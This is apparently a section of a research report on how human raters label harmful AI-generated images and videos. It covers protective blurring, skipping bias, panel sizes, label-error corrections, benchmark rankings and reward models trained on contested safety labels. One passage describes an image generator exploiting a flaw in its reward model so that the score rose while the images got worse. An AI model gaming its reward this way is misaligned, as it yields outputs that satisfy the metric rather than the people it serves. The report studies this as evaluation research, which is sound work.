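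Das and colleagues ran an experiment in which crowd raters each sorted nine images as sexual, graphic, safe or other. Each rater used one of six displays. In three of them, the image started heavily blurred. The rater could reduce the blur with a slider in one, click to uncover a small area permanently in another, and hover the mouse over an area to uncover it briefly in the third.

| Display | Accuracy compared with no blur | Would feel "emotionally drained" by such work |
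| --- | --- | --- |
| No blur | | 40% |
| Medium blur, fixed | −11.5 points | 30% |
| Strong blur, fixed | −26.9 points | 19% |
| Strong blur with slider | −4.5 points | 36% |
| Strong blur, click to uncover | −1.6 points | 51% |
| Strong blur, hover to uncover | +0.4 points | 18% |

Accuracy with the three adjustable displays did not differ significantly from accuracy with no blur, and no display significantly changed how long the task took. Hovering significantly reduced emotional exhaustion, and the slider significantly improved positive mood. But Das and colleagues tested many measures of wellbeing, and judging by the percentages, only about 30 to 40 people per display seem to have answered the exhaustion questions.

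The accuracy results also come from easy images, because the researchers had removed ambiguous ones. A rater can recognise pornography from a small uncovered patch. Hateful pictures are often harder to recognise, since the harm may depend on a badge in the background or on how two people stand in relation to each other. A rater who hovers over the wrong patch could call such a picture safe, and raters who prefer not to look will uncover less of it.

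In the newer experiment by Lewitzka and Takarangi, protective displays did not help. They showed 309 people 32 images, most of them disturbing, and randomly assigned each person to see them in greyscale, with a fixed blur or unaltered. The participants judged whether each image broke rules modelled on Facebook's. They then read science articles for five minutes and pressed a key whenever one of the images came to mind. Mood, anxiety and the number of unwanted memories were about the same in all three groups.

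The judgments hardly differed either. People identified an average of 13.56 of the 14 clear violations with unaltered images, 13.45 with blur and 13.43 with greyscale. But the study had little chance of finding a large difference, because the researchers had adjusted the blur until test viewers could identify the images, chosen images that people judged similarly in every format, and excluded anyone who got more than three of the 14 wrong. They also left the set's ten disputed images out of the accuracy comparison, although these are much more like the hard cases in safety datasets.

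People who saw blurred images reported putting a lot of effort into imagining the missing details. Lewitzka and Takarangi suggest that this may cancel out the benefit of blurring, for example if someone sees a blurred image of a person sleeping and imagines a corpse. It could also distort labels, since a rater who imagines a corpse will probably call the picture violent.

Neither study describes its images as AI-generated, and the "synthetic" images in the experiment by Das and colleagues were cartoons and similar images. Protective displays could cause particular problems with generated images. Greyscale makes blood, ketchup and many other dark liquids look alike. Blur hides extra fingers and melted faces, so raters may find a picture convincing when they would otherwise have dismissed it as a failed drawing. These effects are plausible but untested.

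Another option is to turn the image into a drawing. Sarridis, Papadopoulou and colleagues (2023) tested five filters on 107 people, mostly journalists and human rights investigators. An AI filter that imitates a drawing gave the best combination of lower distress and a recognisable image. This may suit a journalist who needs to know what happened, but it suits a safety rater less well if the policy defines violence as vivid and realistic brutality, as the Nibbler contest's did, because the filter removes the realism the rater has to judge.

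A display can also change a rater's reaction without hiding any facts. In *Evaluation of Emotional Response to Non-Photorealistic Images*, 42 people reacted less strongly to stylised versions of pictures. Greyscale may have the opposite effect. The Psychonomic Society's *Colorful shades of emotional perception* reports that people found unpleasant pictures slightly more unpleasant with the colour reduced. Either effect could shift answers to a question like "How harmful do you find this image?", so scores from projects that use different displays may not be comparable.

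### Who quits and who skips

DIVE's raters had several chances to avoid the material. A tutorial showed them the kind of sexual and violent images to expect. For each prompt-image pair, they first saw only the prompt, then either pressed "Show sensitive content" to see the image or skipped the pair. They could also leave the study at any time.

This arrangement is respectful to raters, but it protects them least from the images that are hardest to predict. An innocent prompt such as "sleeping horse in ketchup" gives little warning of the image behind the button. Pressing the button may also affect how people rate the image. Someone who expects "sensitive content" may look harder for harm or find the picture milder than they feared.

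Skipping creates missing ratings, and these are unlikely to be random. Suppose 100 raters receive the same graphic picture, and the 20 most sensitive would all call it unsafe, as would 36 of the other 80.

| Who answers | Raters | "Unsafe" | Share |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Everyone | 100 | 56 | 56% |
| Everyone except the most sensitive fifth | 80 | 36 | 45% |

If 56% of raters would label a picture unsafe but the most sensitive fifth of raters skip it, the majority label changes from unsafe to safe, even though nobody has changed their mind. If a random fifth skipped it instead, the share labeling it unsafe would stay at 56% on average.

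Replacing raters who skip a picture doesn't remove the bias, because the replacements are also people who are willing to look. With five ratings per picture, the majority would say "unsafe" about 61% of the time if everyone answered, but only 41% if the sensitive raters always skipped.

Skipping also distorts comparisons between pictures. Nobody skips a mild picture, so one that half of the 100 raters call unsafe would still score 50% and appear more harmful than the graphic one.

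A researcher who knows how many people skipped can at least report a range. In the example, the share of "unsafe" ratings if everyone had answered must lie between 36% (if all 20 people who skipped would have said "safe") and 56% (if all 20 would have said "unsafe").

The example assumes that the people who skip would have given the highest scores. Lewitzka and Takarangi found some indirect support for this in a second experiment, where they let 365 people choose a display. Only 14% chose blur and 16% greyscale. Those who chose either found their unwanted memories more distressing, perhaps because they were more sensitive to begin with. But being upset by a picture is different from judging it harmful, and some of DIVE's raters were frightened by images they marked as harmless.

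Skipping may also be too rare to affect the ratings. In *Assessing the impact of contextual information in hate speech detection* (2022), raters could skip a news article and its comments for personal reasons, but none did. In DIVE, all but 20 raters had answers recorded for exactly 55 pairs, including the test items, so either almost nobody skipped or the count includes skipped pairs.

DIVE's quality checks could have hidden some of the problem by excluding people who skipped upsetting pictures. Rastogi and colleagues marked anyone with fewer than 45 answers as low quality and left them out of the main results. If skipped pairs did not count as answers, a conscientious person who skipped 11 would have failed. A safer rule would treat a deliberate skip differently from an unfinished task.

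Dropout is a larger risk in long projects. Gauthier and colleagues surveyed only international moderators with at least three months in the job, so their data exclude people who left sooner. A dataset that takes months to label would similarly underrepresent the most distressed raters if they leave early. The labels could also become stricter over time, depending on who replaces the raters who leave. In the red-teaming groups where women replaced men who no longer wanted to test for pornography, average harm scores might have risen without any change in the images.

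To find out which of these effects matter, a project would have to keep records that datasets often leave out:

| Possible effect | What to record | What would point to it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Habituation | each item's position, and scores for similar pictures shown early and late | late scores are lower even after a run of mild pictures |
| Fatigue | time per item, breaks and quotas | raters miss more plainly harmful test pictures late in a shift |
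| Protective display | what each rater uncovered and for how long | scores for disputed pictures differ between randomly assigned displays |
| Skipping | the rater's group, the reason, and whether the skip came before or after seeing the image | skip rates rise with harm scores, or differ between groups |
| Dropout | every rating by people who leave, and when they left | leavers had scored the same pictures differently from those who stayed |

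## What do contested labels do to safety benchmarks?

A safety benchmark usually combines three to five ratings of each image into one label and then counts the labels. When raters disagree about many of the images, the count depends on who the raters are and how many there are. This disagreement rarely hides a large difference between two models, such as the 66% and 32% unsafe rates that Giakoumoglou and colleagues found for sexual prompts. But it can reverse the order of two models with similar unsafe rates, and it can more than double the reported unsafe rate.

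### How much does the size of the panel matter?

Suppose 40% of a population would call an image unsafe, so most people find it acceptable. A researcher picks five people at random and takes a majority vote. The probability that at least three of them say "unsafe" is

10 × 0.4³ × 0.6² + 5 × 0.4⁴ × 0.6 + 0.4⁵ = 0.317

The panel therefore contradicts the population 32% of the time. Two separate panels of five contradict each other 43% of the time (2 × 0.317 × 0.683). The same calculation for other images gives:

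| Share of people who would say "unsafe" | Majority of 5 says "unsafe" | Two panels of 5 disagree | Majority of 25 says "unsafe" | Two panels of 25 disagree |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10% | 1% | 2% | under 0.1% | under 0.1% |
| 20% | 6% | 11% | under 0.1% | under 0.1% |
| 30% | 16% | 27% | 2% | 3% |
| 40% | 32% | 43% | 15% | 26% |
| 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |

Five raters are enough to label an image that nearly everyone accepts. When opinion splits 60/40, two panels of 25 raters still disagree on the label a quarter of the time, and when it splits evenly, adding raters doesn't help.

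Some of these errors cancel out across a benchmark, because panels wrongly pass images that 60% of people object to at the same rate as they wrongly flag images that 40% object to. But the two kinds of image are unlikely to be equally common. In an extreme case, a benchmark might contain 1,000 images, each of which 40% of people would call unsafe. A vote of the whole population would pass all of them, but panels of three would flag about 350 and panels of 25 about 150. Two teams using these panel sizes could test the same model on the same prompts and report unsafe rates of 35% and 15% without either making a mistake.

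The average share of raters who say "unsafe" doesn't have this problem, because it would be about 40% with any number of raters. It estimates how often a random viewer would object, while a majority vote estimates how many images most viewers would object to.

All of these figures describe only the pool that the raters came from, which may differ from the people whose opinion matters.

### Label errors shrink the differences between models

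Whoever does the labelling will make some mistakes. Sensitivity is the share of unsafe images that the labeller flags, and specificity is the share of safe images that the labeller passes. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, uses a standard formula to show how mistakes by AI judges distort a score. It works equally well for human raters:

measured rate = true rate × sensitivity + (1 − true rate) × (1 − specificity)

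Suppose sensitivity is 80% and specificity is 95%. A model that produces unsafe images 2% of the time gets a measured rate of 6.5%, made up of 1.6 points of correct flags and 4.9 points of false alarms. A model with a true rate of 4% gets 8.0%, so doubling the true rate raises the measured rate by less than a quarter.

The gap has shrunk from 2 points to 1.5, and false alarms add noise to both scores. A researcher would need about 1,100 images per model with perfect labels, but about 4,700 with these labels, to have an 80% chance of detecting this difference at the usual 5% significance level.

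The error rates in this example are fairly optimistic. *When Understanding Becomes a Risk* compared three safety classifiers with the consensus of two raters on 400 generated images. The classifiers matched the consensus on 59.0%, 73.5% and 89.2% of the images. The study used the best of the three, which still disagreed with the consensus on about 43 images.

If sensitivity and specificity are known, a researcher can turn the formula around and estimate the true rate, which is called the Rogan–Gladen correction:

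true rate = (measured rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

This recovers the 2% and 4% exactly, but the result is very sensitive to small mistakes when harmful images are rare. If specificity is 95% but the researcher thinks it is 94%, the estimate for the first model falls from 2% to 0.7%, and if the researcher thinks it is 96%, the estimate rises to 3.3%. Measuring specificity to within one point would take about 1,800 images already known to be safe.

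Errors that vary from model to model are more dangerous because they can reverse a ranking. Suppose model A mostly produces gore, which raters catch 90% of the time, and model B mostly produces stereotypes, which they catch 30% of the time. Specificity is 95% for both.

| | Model A (gore) | Model B (stereotypes) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| True unsafe rate | 4% | 6% |
| Measured rate | 8.4% | 6.5% |
| After correcting both with an average sensitivity of 60% | 6.2% | 2.7% |

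Model B is worse but looks better, and the correction makes the mistake bigger. Fiedler found the same pattern in simulations. When a judge was poor overall and much better at judging one model than the other, applying one correction to both could be worse than applying none. In a comparison using real data from two language models answering biology questions, the corrected result also favoured the wrong model with high confidence.

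There is some evidence that error rates vary in this way for generated images. Peng and colleagues found that their automated judge was less accurate on maliciously edited images than on other tasks, and human raters also agreed less about those images. Checking the labeller separately on each model's output and each type of harm would reveal the problem, but it requires many more trusted labels.

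Someone must also decide what "true" means for disputed images before these formulas can be used. If 40% of people object to an image, flagging it is an error by a majority standard but correct if the standard is whether a sizeable minority would object.

### Do the rankings hold up?

The models at either end of a ranking tend to stay there. *Safety Benchmarks as Measurement Instruments* (2026) ranked 13 language models under different combinations of benchmark and scoring method, with rank 1 the least safe. One model stayed between ranks 11 and 13 throughout, and two models modified to remove their refusals stayed between ranks 1 and 4. The models in the middle, which a buyer would most want to compare finely, moved the most.

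In *UniSAFE* (2026), a benchmark for models that produce both text and images, human raters and a group of three AI judges scored outputs for risk from 1 to 3. Both sets of scores ranked all the models in the same order, and all the task types too, so disagreements about single outputs can average out. But the humans and the AI judges used the same scale, so comparing their scores wouldn't reveal a harm that the scale omits or that both tended to overlook.

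Small samples can make rankings unstable even when the ratings aren't about harm. *UniGenBench++* (2025) compared the quality of ten image models. Rankings based on 100 to 200 rated items had an average correlation of 0.59 to 0.73 with the full human ranking. With 600 to 800 items, the correlation rose to between 0.90 and 0.93.

### More images or more raters per image?

A team that can afford 1,000 ratings could have one person rate each of 1,000 images or 25 people rate each of 40. The better choice depends on what the team wants to know.

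For a fixed number of ratings, rating more images gives a better estimate of how often a model's images seem unsafe to a random viewer than rating each image more times. Suppose viewers call the images unsafe 20% of the time on average, and this share varies between images with a standard deviation of 25 percentage points. The margin of error is about 2.5 points with 1,000 images rated once each, but about 8 points with 40 images rated 25 times each, because 40 images may happen to be unusually mild or violent. *Finding Replicable Human Evaluations via Stable Ranking Probability* (2024) likewise found that rating each document once gave more stable results than rating half as many documents twice.

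Collecting one rating per image works only if the images are divided among many raters. If one person rates all 1,000 images, the result is a precise measure of only that person's opinion. Even with many raters, single ratings can't show which images people disagree about.

A group of researchers at Google and the Rochester Institute of Technology has studied a different problem, which is how many human ratings it takes to tell which of two models better reproduces human judgment. This would apply to choosing between two safety classifiers. In the first paper, *How Many Ratings per Item are Necessary for Reliable Significance Testing?*, Homan, Korn and colleagues (2024) worked with simulated ratings:

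1. They took a real dataset and fitted curves to the average rating of each item and to how much its ratings varied.
2. They used the curves to create any number of artificial items, with any number of human ratings for each.
3. They simulated a model A, whose answers followed the same pattern as the human ones, and a model B, whose average answer on each item was off by a random amount.
4. They checked whether a statistical test could tell that A was better.

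The seven datasets contained tweets, comments, chatbot conversations and product reviews, but no images. With 1,000 items, the researchers needed at least 25 raters per item to identify the better model by comparing each model's average answer with the human average. At one level of difficulty, the smallest sufficient number of ratings ranged from 2,000 for a set of toxic comments to 100,000 for tweets about Brexit. For six of the seven datasets, 100 ratings per item worked best.

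For the toxic comments, 2,000 ratings at 100 per item cover only 20 comments. Twenty items may be enough to detect a statistical difference in a simulation, but 20 images couldn't represent gore, nudity, self-harm, hate symbols and stereotypes about many groups. Homan and colleagues acknowledge that their method measures only random error and can't show whether the items are representative.

A more encouraging follow-up, *Forest vs Tree* (Pandita, Korn and colleagues, 2025), found that 1,000 ratings or fewer could be enough for every dataset tested, almost always with more than ten ratings per item. However, this was true "on at least one metric", so a team that needs a particular metric may have to buy more ratings. In *Building better AI benchmarks*, Korn and Welty (2026) use these results to advise that teams comparing a model with the majority vote should generally buy more items, while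 teams that care about the full range of opinion should buy more ratings per item.

Both of these papers treated every rating as independent, but 1,000 ratings from 20 people contain less information than 1,000 ratings from 1,000 people. Pandita, Welty and colleagues (*Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling*, 2026) accounted for this by resampling real raters together with their rating habits. They used three text datasets: the DICES chatbot conversations, the toxic comments and D3CODE. They created the worse model by randomly changing 30% of its answers. The table shows the smallest budget needed to detect the difference, with the number of ratings per item in brackets.

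| Dataset | Raters' habits kept? | Compared with the majority vote | Compared with the spread of answers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DICES | yes | 5,000 (40) | 1,000 (100) |
| DICES | no | 5,000 (40) | 1,000 (40) |
| Toxic comments | yes | 2,500 (1) | 1,000 (20) |
| Toxic comments | no | 500 (1) | 500 (9) |
| D3CODE | no | 10,000 (100) | 1,000 (100) |

Ignoring raters' habits made it seem that evaluating models on the toxic comments took as few as a fifth of the ratings it actually required. The gap was larger when the two models were more similar. When the researchers changed only 20% of the worse model's answers, 25,000 DICES ratings seemed to be enough for the majority-vote comparison if they ignored habits, but even 50,000, the most they tried, weren't enough when they included habits.

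The advice on how to divide a budget is also inconsistent. For comparisons with the majority vote, one rating per item was best for the toxic comments, but 40 were best for DICES. The toxicity data had only five raters per comment, and DICES gave similar results when the researchers cut it down to five raters. The low number for toxic comments may therefore reflect the dataset's small number of raters more than the comments themselves.

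None of the datasets contained images, so numbers such as 25 raters or 1,000 ratings are only a reasonable starting point for generated media. A team could get a better figure by running the same simulation on DIVE, which records many ratings per image.

### When crowd raters disagree with the official checks

The DIVE images also show how a benchmark's result depends on who labels them. Rastogi and colleagues compared the crowd raters' answers with the majority vote of the contest's policy raters and with two existing safety classifiers, LlavaGuard and ShieldGemma. The policy raters labelled 24% of the 1,000 pairs unsafe, LlavaGuard 34% and ShieldGemma 25%.

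These totals are fairly similar, but the checks often flagged different images. Only 88 pairs got unsafe flags from all three. The published figures imply that about 160 more got two flags and about 240 got one.

| Harm | Pairs | All three say "safe" | All three say "unsafe" | Split |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Bias | 450 | 307 | 16 | 127 |
| Sexual content | 300 | 115 | 51 | 134 |
| Violence | 250 | 87 | 21 | 142 |
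| All | 1,000 | 509 | 88 | 403 |

The checks agreed with each other most often about bias, on 72% of pairs, compared with 55% for sexual content and 43% for violence. But bias was also the category in which all three most often passed images that the crowd raters considered harmful. A developer who used agreement between the checks as a sign of quality would therefore have trusted their bias results most, despite the raters' disagreement.

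ShieldGemma's intended scope partly explains its results. The version in the study was built to detect sexual, violent and dangerous content, so it should not be expected to catch stereotypes.

The size of the gap between crowd and policy raters should be interpreted with some caution because the researchers deliberately chose pairs that the policy raters had disputed or passed. In the full set of contest images, 53% of pairs were called unsafe by a majority of their policy raters, more than twice the share in DIVE. Selecting pairs this way guarantees some disagreement. If five raters pass an image that half the population would reject, the result is partly luck, and a new panel will tend to be stricter.

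The results also depend on how the researchers combined the crowd's answers. They took the higher of each rater's two scores, for harm to self and harm to others, and then used the most common score as the label, which on average only about half of the raters had given. If they had used only the scores for harm to self, the crowd would have looked more lenient and the policy raters' misses would have been less frequent.

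### Is the policy wrong, or does it measure something else?

The policy raters judged whether an image broke a rule, and the crowd raters said how harmful they and others would find it. An image can offend many people without breaking a rule. The crowd's objections therefore show that a benchmark's labels are wrong if the benchmark is presented as a measure of what the public finds harmful, but not if it is presented as a measure of violations of a company's policy.

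However, the gap on bias can't be fully explained by the two groups being asked different questions. The policy raters had a category for stereotypes but hardly used it. They may have passed these images because they didn't notice the stereotypes, or because they had a higher threshold for flagging them than the crowd did.

The higher bar would sometimes be reasonable. One of the DIVE prompts asks for "a group of typical scientists". If the picture shows five white men, some raters will see a stereotype, but some real groups of scientists look like that. The problem is clearer if a model draws white men every time, which nobody can see from a single picture. For this kind of harm, a benchmark would do better to show raters 20 images from the same prompt at once.

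The researchers didn't have data on the policy raters' age, gender or ethnicity. The gap could come from the policy, the training, or having 14 raters with similar backgrounds, and Rastogi and colleagues say they can't separate these explanations.

To test whether the policy or the original raters themselves explain the disputed labels on the bias images, researchers could recruit one balanced group of people, teach half of them the policy, and ask the other half for their own opinion of the same images. If the half taught the policy passed the disputed images, as the original raters did, the policy or its training would be the cause. If that half flagged them, the original raters' backgrounds or habits would be a more likely explanation.

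Policy raters and experts are sometimes more lenient than the crowd and sometimes stricter. Rastogi and colleagues (2024) report that 25% of the images were safe according to most policy raters but unsafe according to the crowd. In the DICES conversations, the experts were stricter than the crowd, and the researchers don't know why. Some violent images in DIVE followed the same pattern. Making the policy raters' standard uniformly stricter or more lenient therefore wouldn't fix the labels.

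### What should a benchmark publish?

The easiest improvement is to state whose standard a score represents. "12% of images broke our written policy, according to five trained raters" is more informative than "12% of images were unsafe", and it makes it obvious when two benchmarks aren't comparable. A developer may dislike the longer version because it makes the score sound less authoritative.

A second improvement is to publish every individual rating, with an anonymous ID for each rater. Other researchers could then change the cutoff, compute the average share of "unsafe" votes, or check whether a few strict raters accounted for the result. Many datasets don't allow this. *Web(er) of Hate* (2025), a survey of hate-speech datasets, found that 48 used a simple majority vote and 78, more than half, reported nothing about the raters' demographics.

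Publishing raters' personal details can put their privacy at risk. A rater's age, gender, ethnicity and education can be enough to identify them, especially in a small project, and their ratings may reveal their views on religion or politics. For *Is Your Toxicity My Toxicity?*, a 2022 study of how raters' identities affect their labels, an outside company recruited the raters and kept their personal details from the researchers. The company also told raters that they had been placed in a particular group because of their identity. A benchmark could publish broad age bands and leave out rare combinations of traits, but then nobody could study the people with those combinations.

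Benchmarks could also report a range, such as an unsafe rate of 9% by one group's ratings and 14% by another's. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?*, a 2026 paper, argues that a majority vote can erase the views of the people most exposed to a harm. A range would make those views visible, but it requires enough raters from every group, because small samples exaggerate the differences. Even if five groups have identical opinions, the gap between the highest and lowest group will average about 2.3 standard errors. A range should therefore come with a confidence interval for each group.

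Some datasets now record disagreement in their labels. *SafeAtlas-VL* (2026) sorts requests and responses into five levels, from "safe core" to "unsafe core", according to how far three AI judges agreed. The share classed as unsafe in a separate set of labels rose with each level. For images, however, the team used two AI judges and kept only the images on which both agreed. This removes the images that people are likely to argue about, so a model could score well on the rest and still do badly on disputed content.

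Where a benchmark corrects for labelling errors, it should also show the uncorrected figure. *ScopeBench* (2026), which tests whether AI agents stay within the limits set for them, reports the uncorrected rate as its main result and uses the corrected one to check how much the judge's errors might matter. This seems sensible, given how much one point of specificity can change the answer. Even a basic confidence interval would be an improvement, since *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) notes that evaluations by AI judges typically don't include one.

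### Twenty-five raters mean twenty-five exposures

Having 25 raters per image instead of five raises the number of viewings for a set of 1,000 harmful images from 5,000 to 25,000. It is harder to justify showing the images to so many people than to pay them. DIVE paid each rater $22.50, or about $14,300 for the 637 people whose answers the researchers used.

A larger panel can mean less exposure for each person. DIVE's raters saw about 50 pairs each and took 37 minutes on average, while the human raters for *UniSAFE* judged up to 3,540 outputs each, 1,650 of them images. If distress builds up with repeated viewing, DIVE's approach is probably safer, even though more people see something unpleasant. Spence and DeMarco's survey of moderators gives some support for this, because only daily viewers were noticeably more distressed. But one terrible image can be enough to upset some people, and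 a larger panel is more likely to include one of them.

Researchers can avoid many of these exposures by asking for more ratings only when people disagree. Suppose a benchmark has 800 images that 2% of people would call unsafe and 200 that 40% would. Every image first gets five ratings, and only those without a unanimous vote get another 20. This takes about 10,200 ratings, compared with 25,000 if every image got 25, and nine in ten of the 200 disputed images still get all 25.

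The method often misses harms that few people recognise. If only one person in ten recognises a stereotype, five random raters will all miss it 59% of the time, and the image will get no further review. The cheeseburger picture would probably pass. Stopping early is therefore reasonable for gore, which most people can recognise, but riskier for hate and stereotypes.

This makes the conflict between accuracy and exposure less severe. The most gruesome images usually need the fewest ratings, because people tend to agree about them. *Designing Toxic Content Classification for a Diversity of Perspectives* (2021), the source of the toxic comments in the budget studies, used existing classifiers to leave out most of the worst comments, since raters were unlikely to disagree about them. A benchmark of generated images could do the same and collect most of its extra ratings on possible stereotypes,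 which are less likely to distress raters.

Those images can still hurt the people they depict, who are often the raters a benchmark most needs. *Is Your Toxicity My Toxicity?* limited how toxic its comments were so that raters wouldn't see too much abuse of their own group. As a result, the study reveals least about how those groups judge the worst abuse.

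## What happens to reward models trained on contested labels?

Bad labels in a benchmark misstate how safe a generator is, but in a reward model they can make the generator less safe, because developers train it to raise the reward model's scores. Standard reward models for text score pairs that raters disagreed on almost as confidently as pairs they agreed on. There is less evidence for generated media, and it points to a more basic problem. Several well-known image reward models were trained on votes about which picture people liked, and on safety tests they score the unsafe picture higher than the safe one more often than not.

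### How votes become scores

Reward models that learn from pairwise choices usually rely on the Bradley–Terry model. Each output gets a score s, and the chance that a rater judges output A safer than output B depends only on the difference between their scores:

P(A judged safer than B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(s_A − s_B))

If two outputs have equal scores, a rater has a 50% chance of preferring either one. A gap of 1 gives the higher-scoring output a 73% chance, and a gap of 3 gives it a 95% chance. Training adjusts the scores until these chances fit the raters' choices as well as possible. Adding 10 to every score changes none of the chances, so the scores have no fixed zero.

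Suppose 60% of raters judge picture A safer than picture B. If the developer trains on every vote, the best-fitting gap between the two pictures' reward scores is ln(0.6/0.4), or 0.41. If the developer takes a majority vote first, the only label left is "A is safer". A larger gap always fits that label better, so training pushes the gap up without limit.

In practice, the same network has to score many other pairs, which limits the gap. If raters overall split 60/40 on thousands of similar pairs and five of them judge each pair, the majority picks the less popular picture on 32% of the pairs, so the gap settles at about 0.77. With 25 raters per pair, the majority picks the less popular picture less often, and the gap rises to about 1.7. Larger panels improve a benchmark's labels, but here they make the reward model more overconfident unless the developer keeps the individual votes.

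Keeping every vote doesn't solve everything, because the model may pool people who disagree for different reasons. In this example, a small group has a strong opinion and a large group has a weak one:

| Raters | Share of the pool | Chance of judging A safer | Best-fitting gap (A minus B) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Large group | 80% | 60% | 0.41 |
| Small group | 20% | 10% | −2.20 |
| Everyone | 100% | 50% | 0 |

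The pooled chance that a rater judges A safer is 0.8 × 0.6 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.5, so the model learns that A and B are equally safe, just as it would if every rater had tossed a coin. But A might contain a stereotype that only the small group recognises. Averaging the two groups' reward gaps, weighted by group size, gives −0.12, slightly in favour of B, so whether B scores higher than A depends on how the developer combines the groups.

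### Confident scores for disputed pairs

In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested how reward models handle real disagreement. They used two datasets, MultiPref and HelpSteer2, in which several people had judged each pair of chatbot answers. Raters preferred opposite answers on 39% of the MultiPref pairs and 24% of the HelpSteer2 pairs, not counting pairs with only slight preferences.

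One of their reward models learned to predict HelpSteer2's helpfulness scores, which run from 1 to 5. Its scores for the two answers in a pair differed by an average of 1.57 points when raters agreed, and still by 1.34 points when raters had strong and opposite preferences.

A good reward model would usually score the two items in a pair closer together when raters disagree about them than when raters agree. The researchers' Bradley–Terry models did this in only 44% to 49% of comparisons between disputed and agreed pairs, slightly worse than chance. Two much larger public models did no better.

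Training on every vote didn't help, although the arithmetic suggests it should. On MultiPref, it lowered the model's average confidence from 79% to 67% on pairs where raters agreed and from 66% to 58% on ties, but the model got no better at recognising disputes. This may be because the model has to predict disagreement on pairs it has never seen. If most raters like long answers, it will score a long answer highly even when raters disagree about length.

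These results provide little direct evidence about harm. Length played a part in about four in ten of the disputes the researchers examined, while refusals on safety grounds played a part in 16% of those in MultiPref and none in HelpSteer2. Wang, He and colleagues (2026) later found in *Diffusion Reward Models* that MultiPref's raters were fully consistent about harmlessness on 87% of the items but took opposite sides about helpfulness on 43%. Harm may look uncontroversial in MultiPref because most answers to ordinary questions are harmless. A set of borderline images like DIVE would give a reward model many more disputes about harm to learn from.

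### SafeSora: from harm ratings to a retrained video generator

In the SafeSora project, Dai and colleagues carried out the whole process for video, from collecting ratings to retraining a generator. They started with 14,711 prompts, 45% of them from real users, and judged that about half could lead to harmful videos. Raters checked the 57,333 resulting videos against 12 harm tags and gave at least one tag to 24%.

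The dataset also has 51,691 preference annotations. Raters chose the safer of two videos and, separately, the more helpful one. Their helpfulness choices were most strongly linked to whether a video followed the prompt.

On risky prompts, the choice of the more helpful video conflicted with the choice of the safer one 53% of the time. Two unrelated choices would conflict 50% of the time, so the figure is better evidence that helpfulness barely predicts safety on these prompts than of the tension between helpfulness and harmlessness that Dai and colleagues describe. Under either interpretation, a project that asks only "which do you prefer?" can't expect to learn which video is safer.

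Dai and colleagues treated contradictory answers as noise and marked them invalid. For example, a rater might give one video a harm tag and the other none, then choose the tagged video as safer. Many of these answers were probably slips, but one of the tags is "debated sensitive social issue", which a rater could reasonably give to a calm video about abortion while finding an untagged video more disturbing. Removing such answers also makes the remaining labels look more consistent than the raters were.

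The researchers trained one Bradley–Terry model on the helpfulness choices and another on the harmlessness choices. The first matched the raters' choices 65.29% of the time and the second 72.41%. How good these rates are depends on how often raters agree with each other. If raters split 60/40 on every comparison, even a model that always picked the majority choice would match a single rater only 60% of the time.

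Finally, the researchers retrained a video generator using a weighted sum of the two models' scores. The generator made several videos for each prompt, and they trained it further on the highest-scoring one. Its videos clearly became more helpful, but their harmlessness scores hardly moved. Contested labels may have contributed, and so may the weighting. Video generators also have trouble refusing a request, whereas a chatbot can decline and explain why.

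### Do image reward models use safety labels?

PickScore, HPS and ImageReward are public reward models that learned from people's general preferences between images. *SafeDiffusion-R1* (Kumar, Deria and colleagues, 2026) reports that ImageReward's developers left sexual and otherwise unsafe content out of its training data.

*Multimodal LLMs as Customized Reward Models for Text-to-Image Generation* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) compares these models with its own LLaVA-Reward on a benchmark that includes pairs of safe and unsafe images. The table leaves out pairs on which a model's scores tied.

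| Reward model | What it learned from | Gave the safe image the higher score |
| --- | --- | --- |
| PickScore | general preference | 42% |
| HPS v2.1 | general preference | 41% |
| ImageReward | general preference, without unsafe content | 39% |
| LLaVA-Reward, smaller version | safe and unsafe labels | 92% |
| LLaVA-Reward, larger version | safe and unsafe labels | 94% |

The general models probably do worse than chance because an unsafe image often follows an unsafe prompt more closely than a safe one does. LLaVA-Reward does much better, though ties are common. If ties count as errors, even the larger version is right on only 59% of the pairs.

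Zhou and colleagues name *UnsafeBench* as the dataset for LLaVA-Reward's safety training, so what the model scores as safe depends on the majority votes of three annotators who worked together and whose agreement (kappa) was below 0.5.

The training method in *Post-Training Frontier Text-to-Image Models by Composing Preference and Rubric Rewards* adds up three scores: a general preference score learned from the 5 million votes, a score for including everything the prompt asks for, and a score for leaving out unwanted additions. There is no separate score for harm, and on a harmful prompt the second score would reward the harm that the user requested. Developers can still filter prompts and outputs, so this doesn't show that the finished models are unsafe.

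In the same work, an image generator trained on the preference score alone exploited a flaw in its reward model, so the score kept rising while the pictures stopped improving and then got worse. The researchers added checks for known exploits, such as unrequested garbled text, but nobody can write such a check for a stereotype that the raters never noticed.

Kumar and colleagues use written descriptions of safe and unsafe content instead of human harm labels. They use HPS to turn the descriptions into points in a mathematical space where similar meanings are close together. The direction from the unsafe descriptions to the safe ones represents safety. If a prompt looks unsafe, the method shifts it in that direction and rewards images that match the shifted version. In an older version of Stable Diffusion, this cut the share of inappropriate images from 48.9% to 18.07%.

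With this method, whoever writes the descriptions decides what counts as harmful, so the disagreement remains. The method also checks the prompt before it steers the reward. An innocent-sounding prompt such as "sleeping horse in ketchup" would probably pass, and the resulting bloody picture could still earn a high score.

*MJ-VIDEO* (Tong, Wang and colleagues, 2025) presents a video reward model built from human ratings of five aspects, including safety and bias. More than a quarter of its 5,421 video pairs came from SafeSora. The model's overall score is a weighted sum, with weights it sets separately for each prompt and video. When safety gets a low weight, a generator trained on that score could therefore gain more from making videos look better than from making them safer. *FIRM-Video* (2026), a newer reward model, reports results on three of the five aspects, leaving out safety and bias.

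### Predicting the spread of opinion

A reward model can handle disagreement by predicting a range of scores for each output. It could then predict the same average but different spreads for a picture that everyone finds slightly harmful and one that some people find harmful and others don't.

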